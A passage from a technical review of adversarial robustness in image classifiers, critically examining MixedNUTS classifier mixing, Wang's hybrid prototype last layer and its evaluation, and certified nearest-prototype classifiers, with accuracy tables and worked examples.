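where z is the rescaled logit. The clamp pulls low values to around zero, the power p stretches high values more than low ones, and s sets the overall scale. (For the slightly negative values that the clamp can produce, the formula keeps the minus sign.) With p = 3 and s = 0.1, clamped values of 4 and 1 become 6.4 and 0.1, so a difference of 3 grows to 6.3. Values of 1 and 0.8 become 0.1 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.2 shrinks to 0.05. Clear leads grow and narrow ones almost vanish, while the robust network's chosen class nearly always stays the same.

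To find good settings, Bai and colleagues attack the robust network once, on 1,000 images, and save its logits. They then try 512 combinations of s, c and p. For each one, they choose α so that 98.5% of the correctly classified attacked images (99% for ImageNet) have a lead too large to overturn. They pick the combination with the fewest clean-image errors whose lead is that large. The attack took about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, and the search took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

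| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accurate network | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accurate network | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust network | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
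| ImageNet | Accurate network | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Robust network | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS raises clean accuracy by 7.86 points and lowers robust accuracy by 0.87 points. Compared with adaptive smoothing using the same two networks, it has lower clean accuracy but about 3 points higher accuracy under attack.

The simplified output of the accurate network has no useful gradient, so a standard attack would overstate the robustness of the mix. Bai and colleagues therefore built a smooth substitute that uses the network's original probabilities and mostly bypasses the reshaping formula. They computed adversarial examples on the substitute and tested them on the real mix. Attacking through the reshaping formula left 42.97% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and the gradient-free Square attack found 12 images that the gradient attacks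 had missed. With the bypass, accuracy fell to 41.80% and Square found no more images. A second way around the missing gradient gave 41.91%, and this close agreement suggests that little gradient masking remains.

Mixing makes the system larger, since every image has to pass through two networks. MixedNUTS needs about 25% more computation than its robust network alone on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet.

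### How often attacks would have to occur

Most of the clean accuracy that mixing adds is not robust. It comes from images that the robust network gets wrong and the accurate network gets right, and an attacker can usually make the mixture misclassify these images by fooling the accurate network. So whether mixing is worthwhile depends on how many inputs are attacked.

Suppose a share q of all inputs come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS makes fewer errors in total than its robust network if

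7.86 × (1 − q) > 0.87 × q

which holds for any q below 90%. For adaptive smoothing the limit is about 72%. Adaptive smoothing in turn makes fewer errors than MixedNUTS if q is below about 41%. On CIFAR-10, where the robust network is already accurate, the limit for MixedNUTS is about 59%. These limits treat all errors alike. If attackers concentrate on the inputs where an error does most harm, as with a filter for illegal images, even a small loss of robust accuracy may matter more than the gain.

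Better training can achieve the same gains without a second network. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained beats MixedNUTS on clean and robust accuracy. A mix could use that transformer as its robust network, but the accurate network in the table is less than 3 points better on clean images, so mixing would gain little. On CIFAR-100, the two networks that Bai and colleagues mixed were 16 points apart, so mixing helped most there.

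## Replacing a network's last layer with distances to class prototypes

Mixing requires a second network. An option that needs less computation is to keep one network and change only its last layer, which turns features into class scores. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang argues that the usual last layer helps make networks fragile and that a layer based on distance is more robust. A hybrid of the two layers raised the measured robust accuracy of all eleven adversarially trained networks Wang tried. But the argument behind it has a gap, and the tests don't rule out other explanations for the improvement.

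### Two layers that can draw the same boundaries

A network's last layer is usually fully connected. It stores a vector w and a number b for each class, computes each class's score w·z + b from the features z, and outputs the class with the highest score. A distance layer instead stores one point in feature space per class, the prototype c, and outputs the class whose prototype is nearest to z. The prototype is typically the average of the class's training features, whereas k-NN on features keeps every training example.

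The two layers are closely related. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) expands the squared distance:

−‖z − c‖² = −‖z‖² + 2c·z − ‖c‖²

The term −‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. The remaining terms form an ordinary linear layer with w = 2c and b = −‖c‖². Using the plain distance instead of its square doesn't change which prototype is nearest.

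The conversion also works in reverse. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) take each class's weight vector w and rewrite an ordinary layer as a comparison of squared distances to the points w/2, plus a constant for each class. If there are more features than classes, adding one suitable vector to every w usually removes these constants without changing any predicted label. The two kinds of layer can then produce the same decision boundaries, so a real gain in robustness must come from the prototypes or features learned in training, not from the use of distances.

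### The sensitivity argument

Wang compares how much a change ε in the features alters each kind of score, as a fraction of the score itself. For an ordinary layer without b, the fraction is

|w·ε| / |w·z|

and for a distance layer it is at most

‖ε‖ / ‖z − c‖

The first is at least as large as the second whenever |cos θ| ≤ |cos γ| · |sin φ|, where θ is the angle between z and w, γ the angle between ε and w, and φ the angle between z and c. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so cos θ is near zero and sin φ is near 1. The condition then nearly always holds, as long as the attacker's change points roughly along w. Real features aren't random, but Wang found a similar pattern in an ImageNet network, whose features averaged 90.01° from the vectors of wrong classes and 66.81° from the vector of the right class.

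The argument has a gap because percentage changes in single scores don't decide the label. Suppose both layers use the cat vector (2, 0) and the dog vector (0, 2), with b = 0. An attack moves the features from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.4, 0.6).

| Score | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product with dog | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Distance to dog | 2.12 | 1.98 | 7% |
| Inner product with cat | 3.0 | 2.8 | 7% |
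| Distance to cat | 0.71 | 0.85 | 20% |

The inner product looks more sensitive for "dog" and the distance for "cat", but both layers switch from "cat" to "dog" at the same point, when the two features are equal. Adding 100 to every inner product would make all its percentage changes tiny without changing any label. The assumption about direction also overstates the attacker's power, since one change cannot point along the vectors of many classes at once. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves open the effect on the final prediction.

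Wang's first experiment still needs explaining. It compared two versions of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, one with an ordinary last layer and one with a distance layer. Under one of AutoAttack's PGD attacks, the ordinary version's accuracy collapsed after a very small ℓ∞ change, while the distance version stayed accurate. But each version learned its own features, so the last layer alone may not explain the difference, and a single gradient attack can't rule out gradient masking.

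Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, removed the first of these problems by fitting different last layers to the same frozen features. On MNIST, fooling the ordinary layer took an average ℓ2 change of 0.91, and fooling a layer with one prototype per class took 1.57. But both had near-zero accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2.

Khan and colleagues credit the prototype layer's built-in margin for its robustness, but a linear boundary has a margin too. The prototypes may instead have ended up in better places because they were trained with a different loss. The PGD attacks also used a different loss for each kind of layer. The prototypes can be converted algebraically into an ordinary layer, and attacking both layers with the same loss would then show how much of the difference in robustness is real.

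### The hybrid and its results

Wang found that a plain distance layer struggles to tell many classes apart, so the hybrid draws on the ordinary layer's predictions as well. It builds each class's prototype from two averages. One is a stored average of the class's features, which each training batch updates slightly:

stored average ← λ · stored average + (1 − λ) · average for this batch

The true labels determine which images count towards this update, and λ is 0.98 or 0.995. The other average comes from the batch the network is classifying. The ordinary layer labels every image in the batch, and the hybrid averages the images' features separately for each label. A learned linear step, the mixer, combines the two averages into one prototype per class, and each image gets the label of the nearest prototype.

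Wang added this to networks from RobustBench and kept their feature layers frozen. The table gives each network's leaderboard rank at the time and its accuracy before and after the change. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.7% → 91.9% | 74.1% → 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 93.4% → 92.0% | 71.3% → 72.9% |
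| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 92.9% → 91.8% | 67.7% → 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43 | 85.3% → 82.8% | 58.0% → 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 73.6% → 73.6% | 42.7% → 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 73.1% → 72.9% | 38.6% → 39.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 17 | 65.9% → 65.9% | 31.5% → 33.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 78.5% → 78.0% | 58.3% → 60.6% |
| ImageNet | 6 | 77.8% → 76.1% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| ImageNet | 16 | 72.8% → 68.4% | 48.1% → 49.6% |
| ImageNet | 26 | 68.0% → 67.7% | 33.0% → 35.7% |

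The top CIFAR-10 network, trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, gained 2.3 points of robust accuracy and lost 1.8 points of clean accuracy. Wang tested only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so the 2.3-point gain is about 58 of 2,500 images, and the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 is about 10. Wang reports no repeated runs to show how much these figures vary by chance.

### Distance or extra training?

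The hybrid networks also got extra adversarial training that the original networks didn't. Wang fine-tuned the new last layer on adversarial examples made with ten gradient steps, for one pass through the training set on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets. Wang doesn't report a control that fine-tunes the ordinary last layer in the same way.

There is some indirect evidence. The lowest-ranked network gained the most on CIFAR-10, and it might also have benefited most from a newer training method. But the ninth-ranked network, which came from the work that introduced the fine-tuning loss, still gained about two points. Wang also writes that fine-tuning on clean images was often enough to improve some networks, but gives no figures.

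Wang also removed or simplified parts of the hybrid on the top ImageNet network.

| Last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full hybrid | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Hybrid without stored averages | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Hybrid without the learned mixer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Plain distance layer | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full hybrid with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

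The plain distance layer did worse than the original on both measures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance itself brings robustness. On CIFAR-100, a plain distance layer improved the fourth-ranked network by 4.6 points, but only under a single gradient attack. The full hybrid improved the same network by just 0.8 points under Wang's complete set of attacks.

In the last row, inner products with the prototypes replace distances, the rest of the hybrid stays the same, and clean accuracy falls by more than five points. This could be because the layer lacks the bias b that an ordinary layer would have learned, and not necessarily because distances are better. An inner product with a prototype c ranks classes as distance does only if the layer also subtracts ½‖c‖². Without that term, the layer favours classes with long prototypes.

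### How the design disrupts an attack

Sorting images by predicted label is an abrupt step with no useful gradient. To train the network, Wang uses the hard labels to compute the output but substitutes the ordinary layer's smooth class probabilities when computing gradients. An attacker who follows these gradients has difficulty because they only approximate how the output changes, and because a tiny step can move an image from one group to another, which shifts both groups' prototypes.

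Wang recognised this problem and designed an attack to address it. The attack computes adversarial examples on two substitutes, the ordinary layer by itself and a version of the hybrid that uses the smooth probabilities throughout, and tries them on the real hybrid. The gradient-free Square attack then targets the real hybrid directly. These checks matter because an early version of the hybrid that used only the batch averages had seemed robust until Wang attacked it through the ordinary layer.

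The attack still has weaknesses. Wang cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and defined the final score as the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Taken literally, this definition is more lenient than AutoAttack's, which counts an image as correct only if it withstands every attack. If two attacks each succeed on a different 20 images out of 100, the score is 80% under Wang's definition and 60% under AutoAttack's.

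Transferred attacks can also fail because of how their examples were made. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested a TRADES network with a neural ODE added to it. The defended network scored 60.9% on AutoAttack examples transferred from the plain network, which itself scored 53.9%. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking, so most of the transferred images were unaltered. It also isn't designed to make a wrong prediction more confident. An attack that kept raising the loss on every image lowered the defended network's score to 52.2%, slightly below the plain network's.

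Wang doesn't specify how the transferred attack handles images that don't fool the substitute. A simple check would be to run the attack on every image and continue after the substitute misclassifies it. A stronger attack would choose one wrong class and push both the ordinary layer and the final distances towards it, so that a jump in the grouping helps the attacker. Croce and colleagues retested nine defences that adapt to their input and found none significantly better than an ordinary robust network.

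### When other images affect the prediction

The hybrid's output for an image depends on the other images in the batch. For example, suppose a single feature has a stored average of 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, and the mixer takes the midpoint of the stored and batch averages. An attack moves a cat image's feature to 4 and makes the ordinary layer label it "dog".

If the batch also contains seven typical dogs at 10 and some typical cats at 0, the batch average for "dog" is 9.25 and the dog prototype is about 9.6. The cat prototype stays at 0. The altered cat is 4 from the cat prototype and 5.6 from the dog prototype, so the hybrid corrects the error.

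If the same image is alone in its batch, the batch average for "dog" is the image itself, at 4, and the dog prototype moves to 7. Wang's formula sets the average of an empty group to zero, so the cat prototype is still at 0. The image is now 3 from the dog prototype and 4 from the cat prototype, so the hybrid outputs "dog". A real mixer might learn to avoid this, but a lone image always contributes its own features to the prototype of whatever class the ordinary layer picked. Groups are also usually small on ImageNet, where a batch of 64 images, the size Wang used for fine-tuning, leaves at least 936 of the 1,000 classes empty.

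An attacker who can submit several images might not need to alter the target image. Suppose an unaltered cat is at 3, and the attacker adds nine images at −20 that the ordinary layer also labels "cat". The batch average for "cat" drops to −17.7 and the prototype to about −8.9, which is 11.9 from the unaltered cat. With ordinary dogs in the batch, the dog prototype is only 7 from the cat, so the cat is misclassified as a dog.

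Croce and colleagues advise testing such defences both with one attacked image per batch and with the attacker controlling the whole batch. Wang reports neither test and gives no results for single images. A fixed set of trusted images could replace the rest of the batch. Each input would then always get the same prediction, and an attacker could not influence it through the other images, but the reported gains might not hold.

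### Prototypes with certificates

Other classifiers use prototypes from the start and come with proofs. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, placed many prototypes per class directly in pixel space and moved them during training. The 1-NN certificate, (b − a)/2, carries over unchanged, with a and b now the distances to the nearest right and wrong prototypes. Their main method, GLVQ, minimises

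(a − b) / (a + b)

which rewards a wide gap between the two distances. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, it had 96.3% clean accuracy and a certified robust accuracy of 79.4%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the figures were only 40.7% and 20.4%, below the 25.3% certified for boosted trees.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained prototypes with the loss that ordinary networks use. Clean accuracy was higher, at 98.3% on MNIST and 45.3% on CIFAR-10, but PGD reduced it to zero on MNIST and about 1% on CIFAR-10. Both methods choose labels by distance to prototypes, so the difference in robustness came from the training loss.

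The certificate can greatly understate robustness when the prototypes are far from the image. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, computed the exact robustness radius with the kind of quadratic programs that work for 1-NN, and accounted for the fact that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. For a GLVQ classifier on MNIST, this raised provable accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 from 34.4% to 67.1% without changing the classifier. They then trained their own prototypes to maximise a tighter bound.

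| Classifier on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 1.58 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 96.9% | 47.3% | 23.7% |
| GLVQ | 95.8% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Prototypes of Voráček and Hein | 97.3% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Best network with a deterministic certificate | 97.0% | 62.8% to 81.9% | – |

The first three rows are exact. Learned prototypes beat 1-NN by a wide margin while storing only 4,000 points instead of 60,000. They also have a better guarantee than the network, although the network's true robust accuracy could be higher than theirs. A network with randomised smoothing did better at radius 1.5, with 81.8% against 75.5%, but could not certify any predictions at radius 2.

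Pixel distance is still a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, so Voráček and Hein also put prototypes in the feature space of an ordinary network, where distances roughly match how different two images look to people. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 80.3%, and they could certify 40.5% of images against changes that are small in that feature space. The certificate gives little assurance against small pixel changes. Accuracy under attack was 49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, 23% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255.

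A certificate for the features carries over to the pixels only if there is a limit on how far the network can stretch distances, as with Sitawarin and Wagner's autoencoder. Khan and colleagues tried to impose such a limit by adding random noise to each training image and penalising the network if the features moved more than 0.032 times as far as the pixels. With one prototype per class, the resulting MNIST classifier kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at radius 0.2, while the versions without the penalty collapsed. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit, so there was no certificate. The average ℓ2 change needed to fool the prototype classifier was 0.194 both with and without the penalty.
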